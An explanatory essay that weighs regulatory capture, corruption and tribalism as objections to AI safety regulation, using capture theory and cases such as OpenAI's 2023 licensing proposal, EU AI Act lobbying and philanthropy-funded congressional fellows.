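# Regulatory capture, corruption and tribalism as objections to government action on AI risk

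## The three objections and the theory behind them

Some people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) closely fear that advanced systems could cause mass death, a loss of human control over AI, or a comparable catastrophe. Safety advocates are the people and organisations who want governments to act mainly for that reason. Their critics answer that the leading AI companies would take control of the rules (regulatory capture), that money has bought the campaign for regulation (corruption), or that group loyalty would distort whatever a government did (tribalism). Each objection may count against acting at all, against a particular design for a rule, or only against the people proposing it.

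Safety advocates propose rules of varying strictness for AI companies. The mildest is disclosure, under which a developer publishes its safety plans and reports serious incidents. Mandatory testing requires someone to check a model for dangerous abilities. Licensing bars a company from training or releasing a model without a licence. Some advocates also want legal limits on the pace of development, so that safety research can catch up, and treaties that would hold rival countries to the same limits. Many proposals cover only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They often identify these companies by a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a legal duty applies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington that opposes most such measures, also points to federal bills that would let the government seize the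 assets of companies it believes to be developing superintelligence.

The case for using law rests on who bears the harm. A company that cuts its safety testing gains speed, while much of the risk falls on people who never dealt with the company. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. Voluntary promises help only as long as every firm keeps them, whereas a legal duty binds a company's rivals too. The argument for treaties is the same, with countries in place of firms.

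### Capture, corruption and tribalism

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry intentionally acts to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This definition follows Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection of studies on the subject. Evidence of capture has to concern the rule's text, how officials enforce it, and what the industry did to shape both.

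Corruption is the use of public office or a position of trust for private gain. Evidence of it would show that a person received a payment or held shares, for example, and used their position in return. Critics often stretch the word to cover lawful influence that money buys, such as campaign donations or grants to research groups. Much of the dispute over AI safety is about this wider sense, because some donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, fund a large part of the field's work. A list of grants shows who paid whom, but to show corruption in the strict sense, a critic must also show that somebody misused a position. Even proof of misuse would not settle whether the policy was a good one.

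Tribalism is judging a proposal by which political or social group backs it instead of by its content. A party-line vote is weak evidence of tribalism, since parties also differ in what they value. We would have stronger evidence if people changed their minds about the same proposal when its sponsors changed.

Capture, corruption and tribalism can easily occur separately. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on methods for analysing AI policy, points out that capture need not involve corruption and often works through superior expertise, the movement of staff between agencies and industry, and control of the agenda. A legislator might take a bribe to vote for a rule that serves the public. Legislators voting on tribal lines might defeat a rule that no company had tried to influence.

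### How an industry acquires its regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many economists at the time still assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. The article became the founding text of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

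Stigler began with what an industry wants from the state, which can coerce people as no company can. An industry may seek cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), or prices that the state enforces. The drawback of cash is that every newcomer to the industry would claim a share. American oil refiners obtained import quotas that cost the public $5 billion or more a year. Half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to them, but they would have had to split it with each new refinery. Stigler hypothesized from such cases that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. A licence to train AI models is a control on entry, so this hypothesis often comes up in the AI debate.

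To explain why a democracy would grant such favours, Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson, whose book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) deals with concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. Suppose a rule takes $10 a year from each of 100 million households and gives $80 million to each of ten firms. The country loses $200 million a year. No household will spend a day studying the rule to save $10, but each firm will pay for lobbyists, and ten firms are few enough to agree on who pays what. According to the economics publication ProMarket (2021), Stigler concluded from Olson's work that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do. In Stigler's account, elections do little to correct this because people vote rarely and on every issue at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will face determined opposition from all ten and earn little gratitude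 from voters.

Stigler's evidence was uneven. His best case was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where roads were better. Those three factors explained about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter on six-wheel trucks. A further test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results, which Stigler himself called "not robust". A later ProMarket essay treats his famous sentence as an overclaim. His figures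 also show that the biggest firms did not always gain the most. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners got import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the argument to AI. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather leave AI to the general law of torts, contract and fraud. But Olson's reasoning applies beyond entry barriers. The people a safety rule would protect are as scattered as any group of consumers, and the companies that would pay for the testing are few, so the theory also predicts that companies will often defeat a safety rule or weaken it until it has little effect.

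### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's account largely left out the sincere campaigners who often support a regulation. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added them in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. He had joined a government council in 1976 to review costly rules, hoping to teach regulators some economics, and was surprised that industry representatives were occasionally afraid he would get rid of the rules. He explained this using the example of American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, bootleggers like them because they shut legal competitors for a day, and officials are content because the laws are easy to administer.

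Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added that a durable rule needs both groups, because moral appeals and campaign money each fail alone. Yandle also observed that the profiteers care more about a rule's details than its principle. Bootleggers, for example, want legal outlets closed on Sundays but would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking. In 1977 Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly devices that clean the smoke, whether or not the plant burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, who would otherwise have lost business to cleaner coal from the west. Yandle's warning signs of such a bargain include grandfather clauses, which exempt existing firms from a duty that newcomers must meet, and rules that prescribe a particular technology.

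The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are sincere, but says the outcome is the same as if the companies had lobbied for favourable laws themselves. Competition gives the companies a reason to want such laws. The technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by around 80 per cent since 2023. The institute's argument is about motive, and it names no AI rule that a company has shaped to its advantage.

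A rule also isn't bad just because someone who profits from it supports it. In the 1990s, courts and regulators restricted logging in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl. More than five million acres of federal forest became off limits to loggers, and timber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser, which owned its own timberland, reported quarterly earnings of $86.6 million, up 81 per cent on the year before, but environmentalists still got the protected forest they wanted.

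### Influence through information and outlook

Industry can also win over a regulator without paying anyone. Officials who must write rules for a complicated product depend on the people who make it, and officials who spend years around people in an industry may come to think as they do. Carpenter and Moss's book calls this cultural capture and notes that the official may be unaware of it. The idea goes back to at least 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would increasingly see things the railways' way as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted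 ever since as proof of capture, shows only what one man with an interest in the matter predicted.

Studies of AI policy have started to look for this kind of influence. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and their stories about what AI is and does served as arguments for some forms of governance and against others. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted industry influence into 27 patterns and found 249 matching cases in 100 articles about the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Both studies provide evidence about access and framing, but a count of cases that match a pattern can't show that a law would have turned out differently without them.

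### Two directions of capture

In entry-barrier capture, heavier rules shield established firms from new or smaller rivals. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled routes and fares on flights between American states from 1938 to 1978. It began partly as a safety measure. According to *Deregulation*, by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a series of fatal crashes at a time when many airlines were near bankruptcy led Congress to conclude that safe flying depended on financially stable airlines and that there should be less competition. The airlines gladly agreed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes an executive who asked Congress in 1938 for protection from "destructive competition". *How Airline Markets Work . . . or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes the resulting law as one the industry succeeded in establishing.

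The law let the sixteen existing trunk airlines, which linked the major cities, keep their routes. Over the next forty years the board received 79 applications to start a new trunk airline and approved none, although passenger traffic grew by 14 to 16 per cent a year. Mergers reduced the sixteen to ten or eleven. The board did not control airlines that flew within a single state, so economists could compare their fares with regulated ones. In the mid-1960s the cheapest fare between Boston and Washington was $24.65. An intrastate airline flying the same kind of aircraft charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route only 59 miles shorter.

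The protected airlines did not grow especially rich. Since they couldn't compete on price, they competed on comfort and the number of flights, and by the early 1970s more than half their seats were empty. A separate body, today's Federal Aviation Administration, oversaw the safety of aircraft and operations, and Congress left its powers in place when it abolished the controls on routes and fares. The airline case is therefore good evidence against restricting entry for the sake of safety, but not against safety rules themselves.

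Weakening capture makes rules lighter, later or unenforced, so the industry escapes control. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture and think that much of the recent alarm about capture concerns this kind. In one of their examples, two federal banking agencies declared the banks they supervised exempt from state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. They also suggest that an industry unites more easily behind weaker rules because these save every firm money, whereas an entry barrier sets some firms against others. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that the old picture of incumbents obtaining entry barriers is increasingly hard to reconcile with reality, particularly since the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation. Most of what safety advocates want for AI is regulation of that type.

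The right remedy depends on the direction of capture. Repealing a rule that keeps out competitors removes a barrier to entry, but repealing one that an industry has already weakened would remove what is left of it. In that case, a stricter rule or a new agency may be better.

### What it takes to show capture

Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture. First, the accuser should state what the public interest is, in terms that evidence or argument could overturn. Second, they should show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, and hardest, they should show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

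A motive to influence regulation doesn't prove capture, since nearly every regulated firm has one. Benefiting from a regulation doesn't prove it either, because any regulation leaves some firms better off than others. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, describes the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug testing. Large firms can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, but the requirement may still be good for health on balance. Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board as probably the closest thing to a complete American case of capture, yet even there they consider the proof that the airlines' own actions caused the board's policy "elusive".

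The test has difficulties too. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes inferring the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed, but that gives little guidance where it has yet to pass any. He and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent may cause them to miss real cases, and a slow change in officials' outlook would be one. The test also applies to past conduct, whereas most objections to AI rules are forecasts. A forecast can still follow the same steps by naming the clause that would tilt the rule, the firms that would gain from it and how they would get it. Carpenter and Moss also allow that activists who value safety more than the public does could capture a regulation, just as industry could.

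### The comparison with no rule

Stigler's followers have tended to recommend repeal when they find evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss first ask whether the captured rule still does more good than harm. Suppose a rule free of industry influence would bring the public a net benefit of 100. If that influence reduces the benefit by 40, the rule is still worth 60, which the public would lose under repeal. They call this weak capture. If the influence reduces the benefit by 130, the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly different one, and the capture is strong. The relevant comparison is with having no rule, since almost every real rule falls short of an ideal one.

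Advocates can make the same mistake in reverse by comparing real AI companies with an ideal regulator. Dickinson discusses biased enforcement and the failings of bureaucracies as part of the "nirvana fallacy", the error of judging a real institution against a perfect one. Without a new statute, courts would still award damages for harm, and the R Street Institute also points to insurers and voluntary standards bodies. Advocates have to show that the rule they are likely to get would do better than these.

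The comparison is hard to make even with decades of data. American air fares per mile fell by 2.0 per cent a year in real terms in the decade after deregulation, but according to Borenstein and Rose they had fallen by 2.1 per cent a year in the decade before. Judging deregulation requires an estimate of how fares would have moved if the board had survived, and such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. AI has no such record. A rule that shelters the leading companies could still be worth having if it made a catastrophe even slightly less likely. But if the companies had weakened the rule until it required almost nothing, it could be worse than no rule, because it might satisfy the public demand for supervision and so prevent a stronger law, as Olney hoped the railway commission would.

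## OpenAI's licensing proposal and its lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2023

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. He was speaking at the first of six Senate hearings on AI oversight. Critics have since cited his proposal as an attempt at regulatory capture, because licensing could keep out competitors. But OpenAI mostly asked European officials for lighter regulation.

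### What Altman proposed

In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were in charge, and Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any project above a certain scale of capabilities, and could withdraw the licence if the developer did not meet safety standards. Before release, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto the internet. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether the model complied.

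Altman told another senator, Mazie Hirono, that existing models did not need such licences. He wanted them for models approaching artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that do most paid work better than people. He also wanted the burden to fall on a few companies. According to the technology news site GeekWire, he said that only a small number could afford to train frontier models, so "there needs to be incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors", and he spoke warmly of start-ups. In a post six days later, OpenAI added that companies and open-source projects should be allowed to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits.

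The other two witnesses disagreed about creating a new agency, but not along commercial lines. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a large company with its own AI products, opposed the idea. She wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, and would accept licences only for some systems. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of OpenAI, supported an agency and compared the review he wanted to the one for new medicines.

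Senators liked Altman's testimony. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI from the days after the hearing, quotes subcommittee chairman Richard Blumenthal calling Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs". OpenAI therefore gained some goodwill from the proposal, whether or not Congress ever acted on it.

### The accusation of capture

Open-source developers had the most to lose from licensing. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or modify it. An agency can stop a company from offering a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. It might therefore refuse to license any open release above the threshold, leaving the strongest models to companies that sell access to them, as OpenAI does. Before the hearing, Stability AI,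 known for an open image generator, had written to the Senate to argue that open models help transparency and competition. beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* links to the letter.

The accusation of regulatory capture spread in the autumn of 2023. In September Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, gave a talk on how incumbents use regulation, quoting Stigler and warning that AI companies were moving toward doing the same. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture. He argued that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control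 AI.

As evidence of motive, critics pointed to a memo by a Google researcher, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", that had leaked twelve days before the hearing. (A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.) The researcher argued that volunteers working with Meta's leaked LLaMA model were matching, in weeks and for very little money, work that had cost Google millions. A company facing such competition would have a good reason to want a licensing law.

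The memo is weak evidence about OpenAI, however. It gives the opinion of one employee at Google, a competitor, who advised the company to work with open-source developers and learn from them. The accusers also had their own interests. Meta was giving its models away, and Gurley and Ng invested in startups. For this reason, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including LeCun's. Dismissing Altman's proposal merely because he had a commercial motive would mean dismissing LeCun's objection too.

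Motives aside, the accusation includes a specific forecast that a licensing requirement would probably favour companies that already have compliance staff and closed models. The strongest objection to this forecast is that Altman's threshold would have exempted nearly all of the small firms the critics were worried about. The critics could answer that an agency can lower a threshold later, and that a start-up hoping to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have to cross it.

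### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

A month after the hearing, the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had worked to lighten the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, while Altman toured the world's capitals calling for regulation. TIME published the article with documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The main document, a seven-page white paper from September 2022, predates ChatGPT and was written eight months before the testimony. But in May 2023, the same month as the testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a warning he soon withdrew.

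The AI Act sorts systems by risk. "High risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must meet requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. A model like GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator at the time, can write a poem or rank job candidates, so legislators had to decide whether to class such models as high risk by default. OpenAI argued against doing so, and also opposed an amendment that would have classed text and image generators as high risk if people could mistake their output for human work. It wanted exceptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and permission to update a model for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

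The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 matched much of what OpenAI wanted. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. It also exempted systems that merely assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Parliament's version would also have required developers of "foundation models", its term for powerful models trained on large amounts of data, to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category, and that it had sent the white paper because policymakers asked for its views.

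OpenAI's lobbying is a partial case of weakening capture by Carpenter and Moss's three-part test. The documents show what OpenAI wanted, and the Act's text moved in that direction. But they don't show that OpenAI caused the change, since Google and Microsoft were lobbying for much the same thing. It is also debatable whether the change harmed the public, because the rejected amendment would have imposed the Act's strictest duties on almost any competent text generator, even one used only for a low-risk task such as writing birthday cards.

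The more serious question was whether the duties should fall on the makers of general-purpose models or on deployers, the companies that apply AI to a risky purpose. Google and Microsoft argued for deployers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines this choice with a mathematical model of two firms, a creator that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both, and the creator then decides how much to invest in safety and performance. A weak standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, presumably because the creator can leave the safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both firms improve both safety and performance. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that the companies' preferred division of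 duties could have been harmful even if the rules for deployers sounded strict.

### Mistral and three governments

The duties Parliament proposed for foundation models met resistance in the final negotiations, this time with a prominent role for Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023 that releases many of its models openly. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs and had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed cited him, unprompted, as an example of an official who moved to a company and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from the Act's requirements.

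In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, at first without sanctions. The three governments wanted Europe to have AI companies that could compete with American ones. Businesses that buy AI were also calling for lighter rules. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes an open letter in which more than 160 executives, from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability.

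The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties but divided them into two tiers. According to Fortune (2023), all developers of general-purpose models would have to document how they trained them, summarise the training data, and have policies on copyright and acceptable use. Models that posed a "systemic risk" would face additional rules. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the Act presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train the model. Experts at the time thought only OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed that threshold.

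In 2023, the law put its heaviest duties on OpenAI, the market leader, while Mistral, a new competitor with powerful allies, escaped them. This is nearly the reverse of what the theory of entry barriers predicts. Mistral's advantage may not last, because the threshold is a fixed number that newcomers will pass as computing gets cheaper, and the Commission can also designate models below it, for example if they have many business users.

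### The code of practice and the delays

Legislators had added general-purpose models to the Act late in the process and left developers' duties rather vague. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to fill in the details. Independent experts led the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part, but model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry did much to shape the code, and cites a June 2025 article by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati that accuses American firms of weakening it.

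Meta refused to sign the code of practice, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed an expert panel on the EU's AI policy in successive rounds. The panel strongly disagreed that Europe should keep relying on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice. One expert wrote that competition made it "wholly unsuitable".

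Meanwhile the Commission was retreating on other parts of its AI policy. In February 2025 it listed for withdrawal the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to help people sue over harm from AI. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, asked whether the Commission was following the American agenda, since the announcement came just as US vice-president JD Vance attacked regulation at the AI summit in Paris. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed to postpone the duties on high-risk AI, due in August 2026, to December 2027 or, for AI inside regulated products, August 2028. Parliament and the member states took up the proposal in 2026.

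The postponement mainly helps companies that build or use AI for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. The part of the Act that deals with catastrophic risk is the set of duties on general-purpose models. Those had already begun to apply in August 2025, and the Commission did not propose to suspend them. The delay is therefore good evidence that business can soften a law after it passes, but it provides little evidence about whether frontier developers have softened the rules on frontier models.

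### Do experts fear too much regulation or too little?

For the best-known study of capture in AI policy, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group, about American policy on general-purpose AI. The interviewees had observed the lobbying closely, and included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them based in the EU or Britain. None was working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI.

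| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards certain risks, measures and policy options | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Directing research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
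| Status | Drawing on the deference officials show to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and close ties with journalists | 7 |

Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important at the time. Several described how companies set the agenda, for instance by telling officials that regulation would lose the United States an "arms race" with China, or by drawing them into technical arguments that the companies are sure to win. According to public records, industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year.

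Most interviewees feared that this influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed attempts to use policy against competitors, and two of those played down the danger. One said that AI companies were not yet seeking protection because their products were not yet commercially successful, a reason that will no longer apply once the products sell. The other thought that talk of regulatory barriers made no sense because the billion-dollar cost of a training run already keeps newcomers out. That argument holds for start-ups that would train frontier models from scratch, but not for open-source developers who adapt models that others have trained.

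A former congressional staffer described how even a mild law can hurt competitors. A large company may ask legislators to require what it already does, so that it spends little to comply while everyone else has to catch up.

The study surveys informed opinion, using a small, non-random sample. The figures in the table count the interviews in which someone thought a channel was important and do not measure how much effect the channel had. Most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it was.

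### Safety research as an argument against law

Companies can also use AI safety tools to set the agenda. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) build on legal scholar Tim Wu's observation that companies can use technology to reduce the burden the law places on them. Some techniques help a company avoid existing rules. For example, it may encrypt data or generate synthetic data, then argue that privacy law no longer covers that data. Yew and Judge say other techniques, such as safety evaluations, open-source releases and alignment methods, help companies shape future rules.

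Yew and Judge's most interesting case is evaluations. Frontier developers have promised to add safeguards once a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and they describe the tests as rigorous science to make these promises credible. But when governments consider binding rules, the same companies describe the science as young. OpenAI did so in a 2023 submission to the US government, and Anthropic did so in its 2024 response to a California bill, where it called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary promises look more credible, which makes it easier to delay legislation. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a small fire to stop a larger one.

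*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that the companies making these promises define what safety means, test whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. When one of them lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

An argument can be convenient for a company and still be right. If the tests are unreliable, a law that prescribes them could keep bad tests in use for years. Yew and Judge say they are not claiming that the techniques fail to protect anyone. They also give more examples of companies making these arguments than of a legislature yielding to them. Their clearest example of a legislature yielding is the AI Act's exemption for open-source software, which Google requested in 2021 and the final law largely granted. Google's request is hard to reconcile with the idea that the big companies were trying to regulate open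 source out of existence.

The paper is still awkward for safety advocates, many of whom promote evaluations as a basis for regulation. The British government's AI safety institute, which tests models from the leading companies, often does not publish what it finds or whether a company acted on it. Unpublished evaluations may reassure people without constraining anyone. Advocates could answer by asking for mandatory tests, published results and assessors whom the developer does not choose.

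### The evidence that companies give regulators

Dickinson argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the industry knows so much more than its regulators. If so, we might expect companies to overwhelm officials with technical material whenever an agency asks for comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected the responses to 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, removed very short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

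In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Companies mostly cited websites and left legal and government sources to their trade associations. Businesses did not cite their own work more often than other groups did, but 64 per cent of their self-citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

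Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. They also note that the companies calling for "evidence-based" policy supply little evidence. But a count of citations doesn't measure influence, and it misses a developer's main advantage, which is private knowledge such as how its unreleased models behave. Earlier research on American rulemaking found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules, while a study of 854 rules found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Companies can also make their case in lobbying meetings, which the citation count doesn't cover.

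### Does weak regulation answer the fear of entry barriers?

Safety advocates often reply to the capture objection that most observed lobbying aims to weaken rules. The European and American records both support them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that much of the industry fought California's SB 1047 even though the bill covered only a narrow class of advanced models. Altman's emphasis had changed by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. Fortune (2025) contrasts his earlier call for a licensing agency with his new advice to keep doing what had worked and avoid "a silly mistake".

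This reply weakens the claim that OpenAI was campaigning determinedly for entry barriers. A company that badly wanted licensing would have pressed for it in Brussels, where legislators were writing a binding law. None of the requests Perrigo describes was for a licensing requirement, and a Commission source complained that OpenAI's staff never said what good regulation would look like. The documents cover only OpenAI's dealings with European officials up to March 2023, so they can't rule out a different approach in Washington.

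It is a weaker answer to the forecast. A company can consistently want light duties on the products it sells now and a licence requirement for the future models its competitors would need, since it would profit from both. Yandle would expect to find the bootleggers in the terms that matter most to competitors, such as whether existing models would be exempt and whether a developer could ever get a licence for an open release. Congress never enacted Altman's proposal, so nobody has seen how OpenAI would have lobbied over those terms.

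Looser rules can also favour large companies. Tech Policy Press makes this case against a European plan to let developers process more sensitive data when they train AI. The plan requires "appropriate" safeguards without defining them. Small firms would struggle to document that they had met such a vague standard, while dominant ones could go ahead on a huge scale. A rule that the industry has weakened may therefore still harm competition.

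Altman's critics have a reasonable case against giving an agency broad discretion over who may build advanced AI, particularly if it could forbid open releases. Their case against duties like those in the AI Act's upper tier, which applied at first to a single model from the leading company, is much weaker. Legislators need to revise the threshold for such duties as computing gets cheaper, or the duties will start to apply to newcomers. The experts in *Governing rapid technological change* strongly supported tougher antitrust enforcement and public investment in computing infrastructure, both of which would help new firms without exempting anyone from a safety test.

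## Philanthropy-funded advisers in Washington and London, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, began a series of articles about how donors who feared an AI catastrophe were influencing AI policy. The main donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon reported that the foundation was paying for staff in Congress and federal agencies, and funded a think tank that had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics saw a conflict of interest, because the foundation and the people around it also had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

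### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the first article, in which Politico found more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had such a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee chairman who had praised Altman in May, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

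The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the fellowship. Open Philanthropy incubated it and gave almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, described how it works. Most fellows have a background in AI or biotechnology. They train part-time for about ten weeks in how Washington makes policy, then talk to government offices and think tanks until they agree on a match. Horizon funds them for one or two years, usually at $105,000 a year. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government.

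The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). Others had gone to the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation. By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

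Some critics told Politico that the network around Open Philanthropy was steering Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain technology companies now. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, argues that effective altruism receives outsized resources because it suits Silicon Valley's ambitions. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He described the programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress to potentially write new laws".

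We know much more about where the fellows worked than about what they wrote. Horizon's profiles mention one who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, whose office had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Neither Lazzaro nor the Examiner traces any clause of an AI licensing bill to a fellow.

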